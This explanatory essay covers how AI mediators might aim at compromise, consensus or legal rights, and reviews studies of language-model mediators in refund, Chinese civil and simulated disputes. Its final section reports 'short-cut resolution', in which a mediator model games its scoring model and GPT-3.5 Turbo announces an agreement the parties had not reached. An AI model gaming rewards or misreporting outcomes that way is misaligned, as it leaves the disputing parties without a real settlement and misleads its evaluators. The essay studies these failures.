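# AI mediators and the choice between compromise, consensus and legal rights

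## What a mediator does and three aims it can serve

In mediation, a neutral third party helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. Divorcing couples use it to divide property and arrange the care of children, companies use it to settle contract disputes, and many countries require it before a lawsuit can begin. Researchers and companies are now testing language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as mediators, and some use them to draft positions that a whole group could support. Whoever builds such a system has to decide whether it should aim for a deal that both sides will accept, a statement that most people endorse, or the outcome that the law gives each side. In many disputes, these aims lead to different results.

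A mediation usually starts before the parties meet. The mediator talks to each of them alone to find out what the dispute is about and screens for violence, fear or incapacity that would make the process unsafe or unfair. The parties then air their grievances, in one room or in shuttle mediation, where they stay apart and the mediator moves between them. The mediator asks questions, repeats back what each person has said, and tests proposals against the facts, for instance by asking a party in private whether they could pay the proposed sum. If the parties agree, the mediator often writes down the terms. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) describes this work from interviews with 21 professionals and reports that American mediators typically train for about 40 hours.

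In adjudication, a judge applies the law to the facts and issues a binding decision. Arbitration also ends in a binding decision, but it is made by a private person or body whose authority the parties have accepted, often in a contract. A mediator can't impose a decision and relies on trust and persuasion, since either side can refuse every proposal. Garcia Ayala and colleagues cite research in which people saw mediated outcomes as fairer than arbitrated ones and more likely to preserve a group's relationships.

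Software came into dispute resolution through online shopping. Buyers and sellers who lived far apart had small disputes that were impractical to take to court, so eBay built a tiered, heavily automated system to handle them. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, trace the spread of online dispute resolution from there to small claims, family and eviction cases. They also report studies in which language models acting as mediators were rated highly, compared with humans, for their choice of intervention and their wording. They found that most courts were still avoiding decisions by AI. A judge, human or AI, must apply the law, but a mediator's role has no such fixed aim.

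### One deposit and three aims

For example, a tenant moves out of a flat and asks for the $1,200 deposit back. The landlord says the tenant damaged the flat and offers nothing.

A compromise is an agreement in which each side gives up part of what it claims. Here the landlord would return some of the deposit and the tenant would give up the rest. A mediator who aims at compromise looks for a figure that both will accept, and does not need to know who scratched the floor. This is useful because the evidence may be poor and the sum too small to justify a hearing. However, it also makes opening positions matter a good deal. By offering nothing, the landlord has already lowered the midpoint between the two positions, and could have done so just as easily with a weak case.

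Consensus is a position that all or nearly all participants endorse, rather than merely accept. If the tenant takes half the money but still thinks the landlord is a cheat, they have compromised without reaching consensus. To reach consensus, they would have to agree on who is responsible for what, for example that the landlord should cover the worn carpet and the tenant the burnt worktop, and base the payment on that. Consensus between two people requires both of them, but a larger group can reach it without everyone. If forty residents and their landlord draw up a policy on deposits, nearly all of them might endorse it while the few people it hurts most reject it. People can also sincerely agree on something false. If the tenant and landlord both believe that a departing tenant always pays for repainting, they will reach consensus on a deduction that the lease may not allow.

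In a rights-based resolution, law or contract determines the outcome. Suppose the lease lets the landlord deduct the cost of repairing damage, but not ordinary wear. If the tenant caused no damage, the landlord returns the whole $1,200. If the tenant burnt the worktop, the landlord keeps the repair cost and returns anything left. The tenant's entitlement is what they would receive if someone applied the law correctly to the true facts. This is different from a forecast of what a court would do, since a judge may misread the lease or believe the wrong witness. Someone still has to establish the facts, and a mediator is badly equipped to do that because they cannot compel witnesses to appear.

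The three aims sometimes lead to the same result. If replacing the worktop would cost about half the deposit, a deal near the middle, an agreed account and the lease could all lead to much the same payment. The results differ most when one side is plainly right. A tenant who left the flat spotless loses money in any compromise, but may still choose one to get the cash this week.

### Interests, rights and power

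All of this treats the $1,200 as a fixed sum to divide or award. Much of the teaching on mediation starts instead from the reasons behind a demand. University of Waterloo's *Module 12*, a course unit on conflict resolution, imagines two customers who want the last orange in a shop. The shopkeeper could give it to the customer he or she likes better, or to whoever arrived first. The shopkeeper could also ask why each customer wants it, and find that one needs the peel for a cake and the other wants the juice. Cutting the orange in two, the obvious compromise, would give each customer only half of what they came for. Giving one the peel and the other the juice gives both everything they wanted. The extra value that both sides get when each yields on what it cares about less is called a joint gain.

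The shopkeeper's options follow a distinction in *Getting Disputes Resolved* (Ury, Brett and Goldberg, 1988), a handbook on designing procedures for recurring conflicts. People can settle a dispute by reconciling their interests, by determining who is right, or by determining who is more powerful. Interests are the needs, wishes and fears behind a demand. Rights are independent standards, which include accepted norms as well as laws. *Planning a Constructive Confrontation Strategy* (Burgess and Burgess) quotes a passage from the handbook that gives precedent, equality and seniority as examples of such norms. Power is the ability to coerce, for example through a strike or a threat.

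The landlord and tenant could use any of these methods to settle the deposit dispute. The tenant may need money by the end of the month to secure the next flat, and the landlord may mostly want fresh paint before new tenants arrive, so a quick refund in exchange for a weekend of painting could suit both. Settling by rights would mean reading the lease and comparing photographs from the day the tenant moved in. Settling by power would favour the landlord, who already holds the money and can wait.

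Ury and colleagues argue that reconciling interests generally costs less and brings better results than a contest over rights, which in turn beats a contest of power. They therefore advise people to begin with interests and keep low-cost ways of determining rights and power in reserve. Much of their experience came from coal mining. *The Problems with Process Bias* (Westbrook, 1989), a review of the handbook, retells the story of the Caney Creek mine in eastern Kentucky, where miners had staged 27 wildcat strikes in two years and 115 of them had gone to jail for a night. Ury and his two colleagues designed a new system there centred on negotiating over interests, and in the following years strikes fell to about the industry's normal level.

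Goldberg also promoted mediation before arbitration in other coal districts. Some company and union representatives with a strong sense of right and wrong resisted it because they thought mediation put too much weight on compromise. Goldberg replied that if the parties could not settle, the mediator would tell them who was right. The mediator gave an oral opinion on how an arbitrator would probably rule, and could not then serve as the arbitrator.

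Westbrook shares the preference for interests but doubts that the ranking holds everywhere. The success at Caney Creek may have depended as much on the designers as on their principles, since Ury spent three days underground to win the miners' trust. Westbrook also asks whether the method works where bargaining power is very unequal, and cites law professor James White's objection that in some bargaining one side gains only when the other loses significantly.

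A deposit dispute comes close to that. The tenant and landlord may never deal with each other again, and once they have arranged the painting, they still have to settle a sum of money that only one of them can have. Talking about interests will not divide it. If the mediator says nothing about rights, the division may depend on who can wait longer. *Interests, Rights and Power*, a handout from UC Riverside's ombuds office, lists the same weaknesses of interest-based talks: people can bargain away rights, and the result often reflects the underlying rights and power. *The Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power To Resolve Disputes*, a later essay on the framework, describes how negotiators cycle through interests, rights and power, and how answering claims of right and threats in kind leads to one-sided outcomes.

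### What the mediator may say about the case

Mediators disagree about whether they should speak about the merits of a dispute. *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) sorts them on a grid with one axis running from facilitative to evaluative. A facilitative mediator only guides the discussion. An evaluative mediator also assesses the case or proposes terms. In the deposit dispute, a facilitative mediator would ask the landlord what the damage consists of, ask the tenant what a fair deduction would be, and help them trade offers. An evaluative mediator might tell the landlord in private that a court would probably want dated photographs, or suggest a figure to both sides.

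*Mapping Mediation (1998)*, a reply to Riskin, concedes that many mediators evaluate and that mixed processes can be useful, but insists that a neutral's evaluation should not be called mediation. The label matters because the parties may hear a neutral person's forecast as a ruling. Others find the two categories too coarse. Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* points out that mediators intervene differently in small claims, family cases and large commercial disputes, and that the models do not help anyone choose what to do at a particular moment. Riskin revised his grid in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003). Even if the distinction is coarse, software builders cannot avoid it, because they must decide whether a system may give an opinion on the merits.

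Riskin's terms don't specify which standards the mediator uses. A mediator who suggests splitting the deposit evenly is evaluating without mentioning the law. In *Identifying the Role of Social Norms in Mediation*, Waldman (1997) sorted mediators by how they treat social norms, which include legal rules and ordinary ideas of fairness. In Waldman's norm-generating model, the mediator leaves out legal norms and invites the parties to create the standards for their own agreement. In an example from Wolters Kluwer's *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?*, neighbours who quarrel over music would decide between themselves what a reasonable neighbour does.

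A norm-educating mediator tells the parties about the norms that bear on their dispute but does not press them to adopt any. Family mediators often work this way when they explain how much weight the law gives to children's welfare. A norm-advocating mediator insists that the agreement respect the norms. *Mediation and Social Norms* (Irvine, 2009) recounts Waldman's example of a hospital mediator who helps an intensive-care team discuss a patient's decision to end treatment and requires them to build the relevant legal and ethical rules into any agreement.

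In the deposit dispute, a norm-generating mediator would not bring up the lease. A norm-educating mediator would explain that the lease allows deductions for damage but not for wear, and would still let the tenant accept half the money. A norm-advocating mediator would refuse to help write an agreement that charged the tenant for wear. A landlord with many flats is a repeat player (a party that has many similar disputes and learns from them) and probably knows the rule already. A first-time tenant may not, so a mediator's silence about the law hurts the tenant more. Irvine says the norm-educating approach can give some protection to weaker or less articulate parties because the norms act as a backstop, although the parties remain free to ignore them.

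Irvine's main complaint is that British mediators misdescribed their own work. Their websites said that mediators avoid "taking sides, making judgements or giving guidance", while much of the profession had moved on to educating people about norms or even advocating them. One mediator in a Scottish study described reminding couples of the legal position if they were going against the law's principles. Irvine suggests that in difficult cases mediators get little help from models or codes of ethics and rely on their own values, which they have often never put into words.

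### Why an AI mediator needs a stated aim

A human mediator can work for years with an unspoken aim and adjust it from case to case. The developers of an AI mediator set its aim in advance for every dispute it will handle, even if they never discuss it. Under a neutral-sounding instruction such as "Help the parties reach an agreement", a case in which the tenant gives up the whole deposit counts as a success. If developers train the model by rewarding replies that both parties rate highly, it learns to seek acceptability, and a tenant who has never read the lease may be happy with a poor deal. Developers also need a measure for comparing versions of the system. A settlement rate favours compromise, a vote on endorsement favours consensus, and a match with correct legal outcomes favours rights.

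Garcia Ayala and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering commercial incentives. If an agent is judged by mediators' satisfaction scores, it may simply align with mediators' decisions. An agent that earns its maker a fee per agreement may rush cases and favour whoever is best placed to decide quickly. In the deposit dispute, that could well be the landlord, who has been through such disputes before. And if high-paying mediators supply a large share of the feedback, their preferences will weigh too heavily in later training.

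The same researchers describe an imaginary agent that shows on a screen the range of terms both sides might accept. They warn that the agent could present a quick cash settlement, which a lawyer in the room prefers, as the most successful outcome for the whole group. These arguments rest on imagined designs that the researchers did not test with real parties. A fee or a score would predictably push a working system toward the outcomes it rewards, but how strongly is still unknown.

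A system is not neutral just because its instructions leave the matter out, either. A language model's training text probably includes plenty of tenancy law and advice about meeting halfway, and without direction the model may mention the lease to one tenant and not to the next. Explicit instructions would state whether the system explains the relevant rule, whether it may say who is probably right, and what it does when someone is about to accept far less than the lease provides. Irvine urged mediators who educate or advocate to say so to their clients and spell out the norms they use. The operator of an AI mediator could do this in two sentences on the opening screen.

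## An AI mediator in a refund dispute

In September 2026, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reported an experiment in which OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mediated live disputes over an online purchase. The experiment compared GPT-5 with untrained human mediators and with no mediator. It measured whether the two sides settled, how the seller's mood changed and how much each side valued the deal, but not who was in the right.

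### From rewording messages to live mediation

One of the first systems of this kind, *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023), did less. It was a chat platform for small disputes, built around GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. If a user typed an insult, the platform offered a calmer version, which the user could send, edit or ignore. GPT-4 could also draft messages for a human mediator or, as an experimental feature, write to the parties itself. The prompt contained instructions to stay neutral and guide the parties towards "an amicable settlement that is acceptable to both parties", but did not mention the law.

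In one example, a person complains that they reported a water leak weeks ago, that the other person did nothing, and that they will go to court unless it is fixed. GPT-4's version keeps the reminder, drops the accusation and replaces the threat with a hope of finding a solution "before considering legal action". This is more polite, but it also gives a landlord less reason to hurry. The researchers were concerned instead that GPT-4 could appear to take sides, as when it wrote that the packaging was partly responsible for a camera breaking in the post. They had not yet tested the platform with real disputants, and warned that biased or inaccurate messages could lead to an unfair outcome.

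*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) then compared GPT-4o with people on 50 invented disputes. Both chose from 13 types of intervention, such as encouraging flexibility or proposing a solution, and wrote a message to the parties. Evaluators who did not know which responses were the model's rated its choice at least as good as the person's in 62% of the disputes, and its message in 84%. None of the writers or evaluators had trained as mediators or spoke English as a first language, which may have helped the model.

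In one dispute, a person asks someone to delete a picture of them from social media, and the other person refuses and mocks them. The human writer told the second person to delete it because keeping it without consent was illegal. In Waldman's terms, the writer was advocating a norm. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny, and the evaluator preferred that message. Tan and colleagues report that human messages often received lower ratings when they assigned fault or proposed very specific solutions, since this may not suit a mediator's role. If the law did give the first person a right to have the picture removed, they would not have learned about it from GPT-4o's message.

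Researchers at the University of Southern California and elsewhere wrote a refund dispute for people to act out. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dialogues, in which the buyer and seller receive conflicting scripts. The buyer has paid $75 for a replica Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a terminally ill nephew and received one with another player's name. According to the buyer's script, the website clearly advertised Bryant's jersey and the seller has since removed the name. According to the seller's script, the website clearly stated that the jersey was not for any specific player, and all sales were final. Each has also posted an insulting review of the other. They negotiate whether the buyer gets a full, partial or no refund, whether each withdraws their review, and who apologises. In about 18% of the human conversations, someone walked away without a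 deal.

In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (2025), Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT read recorded KODIS disputes and decide when a mediator should step in. GPT chose to intervene more in disputes where people reported frustration or failed to settle. Their longer paper from March 2026, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, reports a comparison with novices in which 71 of 106 raters preferred the model's intervention and 35 preferred the human's.

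The same paper reports on 98 live disputes with novice human mediators. The parties settled 81% of the time when the mediator intervened and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be chance. No AI took part in the live conversations, but GPT-4o later indicated where it would have intervened. Among the novices whose timing was closest to the model's, 11% of disputes ended in a walk-away, compared with 29% among the rest. This is weak evidence that the model would mediate well, because in an easy dispute a novice and GPT-4o might both choose not to intervene, and the parties would settle anyway.

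### What the mediators knew and were told

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to play the seller in a refund dispute. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because many human buyers in KODIS never get angry and the researchers wanted disputes that needed a mediator. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had another Prolific worker as mediator, and 59 had none.

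The buyer and seller took turns writing messages. After eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away. The mediator could step in after any message. In the AI condition, GPT-5 mini, a smaller and faster model, followed the conversation and rated the need to intervene from one to ten. When the rating was above seven, GPT-5 wrote a message.

The human mediators and the AI received nearly identical instructions. They were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to intervene if the parties became hostile, got stuck, misunderstood each other or asked for help. They could also intervene if one side made "unreasonable demands that the other party can't possibly meet". By this definition, a demand is unreasonable if the other side can't meet it, even if the demand is justified. The researchers also told the AI to act neutrally and guide the parties to a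 "voluntary agreement".

Every mediator could see numbers showing how much each of the four issues mattered to each side. This was a large advantage over most real mediators, who have to infer priorities from what people choose to reveal. Before the chat, each seller divided 100 points among the issues, and the researchers gave the buyer model a fixed set of weights.

Everyone had a financial reason to settle. A seller earned $3.50 for taking part and up to $3 more, depending on how well the deal matched their points. If the parties agreed, a human mediator earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3, which rose with the share of the possible joint gain that the deal captured. If either side walked away, nobody got a bonus. Garcia Ayala and colleagues had worried about agents that earn a fee per agreement, and the human mediators here were paid that way.

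### What changed with an AI mediator

Disputes ended in a walk-away 47.3% of the time with the AI mediator, 58.0% with human mediators and 54.2% with no mediator. If the type of mediation made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear about half the time (p = .53). The experiment therefore does not show that AI mediation leads to more settlements, though with 50 to 59 disputes in each group it could easily have missed a modest effect.

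The change in the sellers' tone was clearer. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to estimate how much anger, fear, sadness, joy and compassion each message expressed, on a scale from zero to one. The sellers' combined score for anger, fear and sadness averaged 0.24 just before the AI's messages and 0.18 just after. It did not drop significantly after the human mediators' messages. To check whether the sellers were calming down anyway, the researchers had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have intervened in the unmediated chats, and they found no significant drop at those points either. Joy and compassion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but the evidence that they rose more than in the other groups was weak (p = .11).

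These emotion scores are rough. When the researchers asked people to rate 50 of the sellers' messages, their ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). A seller can also become calmer without getting a fairer deal, since someone who stops complaining, such as a tenant in a deposit dispute, may be satisfied or may have given up.

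The mediators differed most in what they proposed. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, and the human mediators at 7% of theirs. One human mediator told the parties that if a refund was impossible, they would have to give up something else. The AI offered specific packages. In one, the buyer would post a short apology, and the seller would remove the bad review and give 20% store credit. In another, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund but pay for the shipping.

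Hale and Gratch suggest that this makes the AI more of an evaluative mediator, but its proposals were about what the two sides might accept. If the website did promise a Bryant jersey, the buyer would be apologising for a justified complaint under the first package and paying postage for the seller's mistake under the second.

Trade-offs help most when the two sides care about different things. The researchers measured this by comparing the two lists of weights:

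*Integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the buyer's and seller's weights*

Cosine similarity is 1 when both sides divide their points the same way and 0 when they care about entirely different issues, so a higher integrative potential means more room for joint gains. The buyer's weights and the sellers' average weights give a potential of only about 0.08, because both put the refund first. A seller who cared only about removing the buyer's review would raise it above 0.7.

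As the potential rose, the deals' combined value to both sides rose more with the AI mediator than with the human ones, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .056). The effect was significant for the sellers' own points (p = .04) but not for the buyers' (p = .16). This analysis left out the unmediated disputes, so it can't show that the AI did better than no mediator. Because the researchers counted each walk-away as zero points, a higher average could come from better deals or simply from more of them.

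### Novices, a simulated buyer and small stakes

The human mediators were crowd workers without professional training, so they set a low standard for the AI to beat. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared an AI system with professional mediators, but only in preparing one party for a negotiation. Thirty-eight students prepared for an imaginary dispute between roommates over chores, guests and noise, some with the AI and others with a professional. Both groups came to trust their mediator more and became more confident of a good outcome for everyone. The AI also estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals, which suggests that a mediator like Hale and Gratch's might work without seeing both sides' points.

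However, 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important. Too much agreement from the AI may have made students less flexible. In a second study with 22 students, the AI had new instructions to challenge vague answers and test expectations, and the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Bergen and Kraus did not follow any of the students into an actual negotiation.

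The simulated buyer is a bigger problem. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had four language models play both sides of the jersey dispute. One side walked away in 53% of the disputes between two copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, in none of those between two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 13% of the human conversations used for comparison. The models also expressed more anger than people did. GPT-4o was not one of the four, but the results show how much can depend on the choice of model.

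Hale and Gratch's figures also suggest that GPT-4o was an unusually difficult buyer. Without a mediator, 54.2% of their disputes failed, three times the rate among the human pairs in KODIS, although their sellers had more reason to settle. KODIS paid participants $0.70 after a walk-away, while the new study paid no bonus. An AI mediator might have less anger to calm between two people. A human buyer might also respond differently from GPT-4o to a package that another model had put together.

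Finally, the dispute was a role-play, so nobody had really lost $75 or a good reputation. The most a seller could lose by walking away was $3. When participants ranked their priorities again after the dispute, the new ranking matched the old one only moderately (a correlation of 0.58), so the points are an imprecise record of what people wanted even in the role-play. In a real dispute, a party may also need the money quickly or fear the other side, and these participants faced neither pressure.

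### How joint points rank the possible deals

Hale and Gratch calculate how much a deal is worth to each side with the same formula as KODIS:

*Points for one side = sum over the issues of (weight × level achieved)*

The weight is the number of points the side gave to an issue. The level is 1 if the side gets what it wants on that issue and 0 if it doesn't, and a partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides. Joint points are the buyer's points plus the seller's.

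The buyer model's weights were 57 for a refund, 16 for having the seller's review withdrawn, 14 for keeping its own review and 13 for an apology. On average, the human sellers gave 38.9 points to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to having the buyer's review withdrawn, 15.7 to keeping their own review and 15.1 to an apology. Suppose that both sides withdraw their reviews and nobody apologises. The deals then compare as follows:

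| Outcome | Buyer's points | Average seller's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 57 + 16 = 73 | 30.3 | 103.3 |
| Half refund | 28.5 + 16 = 44.5 | 19.45 + 30.3 = 49.75 | 94.25 |
| No refund | 16 | 38.9 + 30.3 = 69.2 | 85.2 |
| Walk-away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full refund comes first because the buyer cares more about getting the money than the average seller cares about keeping it. It would come first by the same margin if the seller had sent exactly what the website described. But if a seller gives 70 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to having the buyer's review withdrawn, the full refund is worth 73 + 30 = 103 joint points and no refund is worth 16 + 100 = 116. The ranking reverses, although the facts about the jersey are the same. This happens whenever a seller gives more than 57 points to avoiding a refund. That is less than one standard deviation above the average,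 so some sellers in the experiment probably gave that many. Outside the laboratory, a seller who knew that a mediator used such a score could exaggerate how much they cared about avoiding a refund.

The other issues work the same way. Participants gave points to receiving an apology but none to avoiding making one, so if both sides apologise, the joint score rises by 13 + 15.1 = 28.1 points, more than the 18.1-point difference between a full refund and none. Withdrawing the buyer's review adds 30.3 points for the seller and takes 14 from the buyer, so it raises the joint score even if the review accurately warns other customers.

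A court would start with what the website said. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-313*, a state law on the sale of goods, a description that forms part of the basis of the bargain creates a warranty that the goods will match it. The seller therefore had to supply a Kobe Bryant jersey if that is what the website called it, but the buyer would have no claim on this ground if the website offered a Lakers jersey with no particular player. The result doesn't depend on how much either party wants to get or avoid the refund.

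This question has no answer in the experiment, because the two scripts contradict each other and the researchers did not supply a true version of the listing. This suits KODIS, whose designers wanted people to argue over facts. To find out whether an AI mediator protects entitlements, researchers would have to write the listing and let the mediator ask for it. They could then vary the listing while keeping both sides' preferences the same, and see whether the settlements change.

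Because walking away scores zero, any deal that gives the buyer something scores higher than refusing, even if the seller owes the full $75. For example, a buyer who drops the demand for a refund and only gets the seller's review withdrawn receives 16 points. A real buyer might still take the claim to court, so refusing would have some walk-away value (what a party can expect, after costs and delay, without an agreement), but this measure counts it as zero.

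Other studies also favour agreement over rights in how they classify or score disputes. Kwon and colleagues label statements in the jersey dispute as cooperative, neutral or competitive. They count concessions as cooperative, but appeals to rules or fairness as competitive, like threats and accusations. Simulations of mediation often measure agreement and satisfaction. *SoCRATES* (2026), a test of eight AI mediators in simulated conflicts, scores them on how much of the remaining disagreement they resolve, and the best resolved about a third. A mediator would score lower if one party was right and refused to compromise.

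## Simulated mediation of Chinese civil disputes

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from real Chinese disputes. Unlike the jersey dispute, each comes with a single set of facts and a list of applicable laws. In the paper's system, AgentMediation, language models play the mediator and all the parties. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and AAAI, a large AI conference, published the final version in March 2026.

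### From a case file to a simulated session

China's Supreme People's Court keeps a database of resolved disputes. Each entry describes the background, how officials handled the case and which legal provisions apply, but leaves out the conversation to protect privacy. Chen and colleagues took 330 civil disputes from it, used GPT-4o to extract the parties, facts and points of contention from each, and checked the results by hand. In one case, Sun agreed in 2009 to transfer to Gong the right to use a publicly managed flat for 6,700 yuan per square metre. The paperwork stalled, the local government halted such transfers in 2023, and Sun sued to get the flat back. The entry lists three articles of the Civil Code and an official opinion on mediating price disputes.

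A simulated session has five stages. First, the mediator and the parties read the same summary. They then introduce themselves and state their claims. In the third stage, the mediator receives the facts from the case file, as if an investigation had just ended, and drafts a proposal that sets out the disputed points, the relevant law and a solution. The parties bargain over it for up to five rounds. The mediator then writes a final proposal, and each party accepts it, rejects it or stays undecided. Unlike a Chinese judge who mediates a case, the simulated mediator cannot go on to decide it.

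The researchers varied how the parties bargain by using the Thomas-Kilmann model, which sorts people by how hard they pursue their own concerns and how far they try to meet the other side's. A competing party pushes hard for its own concerns and does little to meet the other side's, while an accommodating party does the reverse. A collaborating party does a lot of both, an avoiding party does little of either, and a compromising party does a moderate amount of each. None of these styles describes someone who asks for exactly what they are owed, so a tenant who left the flat spotless and wants the whole deposit back might well look like a competing party.

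In some sessions only one randomly chosen party had a style, and in others everyone had the same one. The researchers ran more than 14,000 sessions, mostly with DeepSeek-V3-0324, a Chinese model from March 2025, in every role. To check realism, legal experts wrote their own versions of 20 mediations, and experts then compared these with the simulated ones on 18 points. They saw no difference in most comparisons. This shows that the sessions resemble what lawyers imagine happens, which may differ from real mediation.

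### Four measures of the outcome

The success rate is the share of sessions in which every party accepts the final proposal. For satisfaction, the model playing each party rates the result in character, on five levels from very low (0) to very high (4). For consensus, a model reads the session as an outsider and rates how far the parties have converged, on the same five levels. It rates litigation risk, the chance that the dispute will escalate into a lawsuit, in the same way. The researchers convert the last three measures to a scale of 0 to 100:

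*Score = 100 × average level ÷ 4*

A score of 50 therefore corresponds to "medium" and 75 to "high". None of the four measures compares the terms of the deal with the law. When all the parties had the same style, the results were as follows:

| Style of all parties | Success rate | Consensus | Satisfaction | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 70.96 | 54.77 | 24.00 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 76.25 | 61.10 | 19.00 |
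| Compromising | 99% | 75.25 | 58.67 | 19.25 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 75.50 | 53.35 | 16.75 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 60.75 | 44.73 | 25.50 |
| Competing | 11% | 33.00 | 35.00 | 64.00 |

When the researchers rewrote the case summaries to add misconduct, such as deception, as a cause of the dispute, the success rate fell from 82% to 36%. A low rate might be appropriate here, since someone cheated out of money has good reason to refuse to settle for less than the full amount.

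### Surface-level consensus

Chen and colleagues note that the accommodating parties nearly always agreed and reached high consensus but were less satisfied than the compromising ones. They call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but stay dissatisfied because they have suppressed their own needs to keep the peace.

The 22-point gap between the accommodating parties' consensus and satisfaction scores is weak evidence for this, because the two scores measure different things and the gap was at least 15 points for the compromising and collaborating parties as well. Comparing satisfaction across styles makes more sense. Accommodating parties scored 5.3 points lower than compromising ones, a statistically significant difference but only about a fifth of one level. They scored just 1.4 points lower than parties with no assigned style, but those parties settled less often,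 which probably lowered their average.

The size of the difference also varies a lot between experiments. In a follow-up on 100 of the disputes, accommodating parties averaged 47.20 and compromising ones 67.38. With another Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus, the averages were 68.01 and 70.03, and the difference disappeared when the parties could change their style during the session.

The instructions make some difference in satisfaction ratings likely. The model playing an accommodating party has instructions to put other people's interests first. It then chooses its satisfaction level from a list in which "low" describes someone who "outwardly accepted the result" but feels regret inside. It may choose a lower rating simply because that description fits its role.

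Three legal experts rated satisfaction in 50 sessions, and DeepSeek's ratings agreed only weakly with their majority view (Cohen's kappa of 0.358, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The experts agreed with each other no better (0.344), so their ratings are a weak check on the model's. Agreement with the model was higher for consensus (0.519) and litigation risk (0.672), which are easier to judge from a transcript. A study of small claims in Albuquerque asked real litigants how satisfied they were, which was impossible here because the parties were simulated.

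If the accommodating parties gave up too much, the outside ratings did not reflect it. The instructions for rating litigation risk list "over-accommodation that suppresses core demands" as a sign of medium risk, but the all-accommodating sessions received the lowest risk score in the table, a good result for a court that wants fewer lawsuits.

Average satisfaction also doesn't show which party gave way. If one party yields and the other gets everything, a low rating and a high one average out to medium. When only one party was accommodating, average satisfaction was 54.21, almost the same as with no assigned style. The accommodating party's satisfaction and share of the money would have to be reported separately to show whether the agreement disadvantaged it.

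### Who paid for 34 dead sheep

One published session shows how this can happen. A villager was herding a farmer's sheep when they ate chemically treated corn outside a third villager's shed. Thirty-four sheep died, and the farmer demanded 50,000 yuan. The mediator first proposed that the herder pay 50% of the loss, the corn's owner pay 30%, and the farmer bear the remaining 20%. These shares were meant to reflect both fault and ability to pay.

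The corn's owner had offered 1,000 yuan and kept saying that more was unaffordable. The mediator suggested one figure after another between the latest offer and the farmer's latest demand, and they ended at 6,500 yuan instead of the 15,000 in the first proposal. The herder agreed to pay 23,500. The farmer had offered to bear 15% of the loss, or 7,500 yuan. These sums don't cover the whole loss:

*50,000 − 23,500 − 6,500 − 7,500 = 12,500 yuan*

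In the final proposal, the mediator added the missing 12,500 yuan to the farmer's share, bringing it to 20,000 yuan, or 40% of the loss. During the bargaining, the mediator had said that total compensation would be about 29,000 yuan, but not that this would double the farmer's share from the first proposal.

The mediator had also warned that a court might hold the herder responsible for up to 70% of the loss, and that enforcing a judgment could take one or two years. Seventy percent is 35,000 yuan, more than the two villagers together would pay under the final proposal. The farmer might still prefer 30,000 yuan within six months to a long and uncertain lawsuit. But in the printed dialogue, the mediator never compared the final sum with the possible judgment or cited a specific law. Chen and colleagues present the session as an example of neutral guidance towards a balanced resolution.

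### ProMediConv and short-cut resolutions

In *ProMediConv* (September 2026), Wei, Li and colleagues found superficial agreement in a different set of cases. They used language models to rebuild 972 cases from Chinese books on mediation as dialogues that fit the recorded facts and outcomes, then tested AI mediators on simulated parties. The general models were small or old by 2026 standards: GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These models resolved between 68% and 86% of disputes within 20 turns, depending on the model and the prompt. Two models trained on Chinese law resolved 54% to 66%.

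ProMediAgent, a mediator trained for the same study, first learned to imitate the choice of strategies in the rebuilt dialogues. It then practised on simulated parties, while another model rewarded it for improving or resolving the situation. This practice raised its success rate from 77% to 91%.

Wei and colleagues also track each party through four states: denying responsibility, admitting part of it, negotiating over details and accepting the resolution. They measure the average number of steps that the parties move forward, which they call mean attribute difference. Practice raised it only from 0.97 to 0.99, so the reward for agreement produced many more resolutions but hardly any more movement in the parties' positions. The researchers attribute this to the lack of any direct signal about those positions in the reward.

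In a failure called short-cut resolution, a mediator exploits the scoring model by ending the dialogue with a superficial agreement before dealing with everyone's claims. In one example, two cats belonging to Mr Li attacked Mrs Qiu's dog, then bit and scratched Mrs Qiu after she kicked at them. GPT-3.5 Turbo told Li that the owner bears the main responsibility and announced that both parties had agreed to compromise, without naming a sum. ProMediAgent took two more turns and reached a deal in which Li would pay part of the medical costs. Both dialogues counted as successes, but the first scored 1.5 steps and the second 3.0, the maximum.

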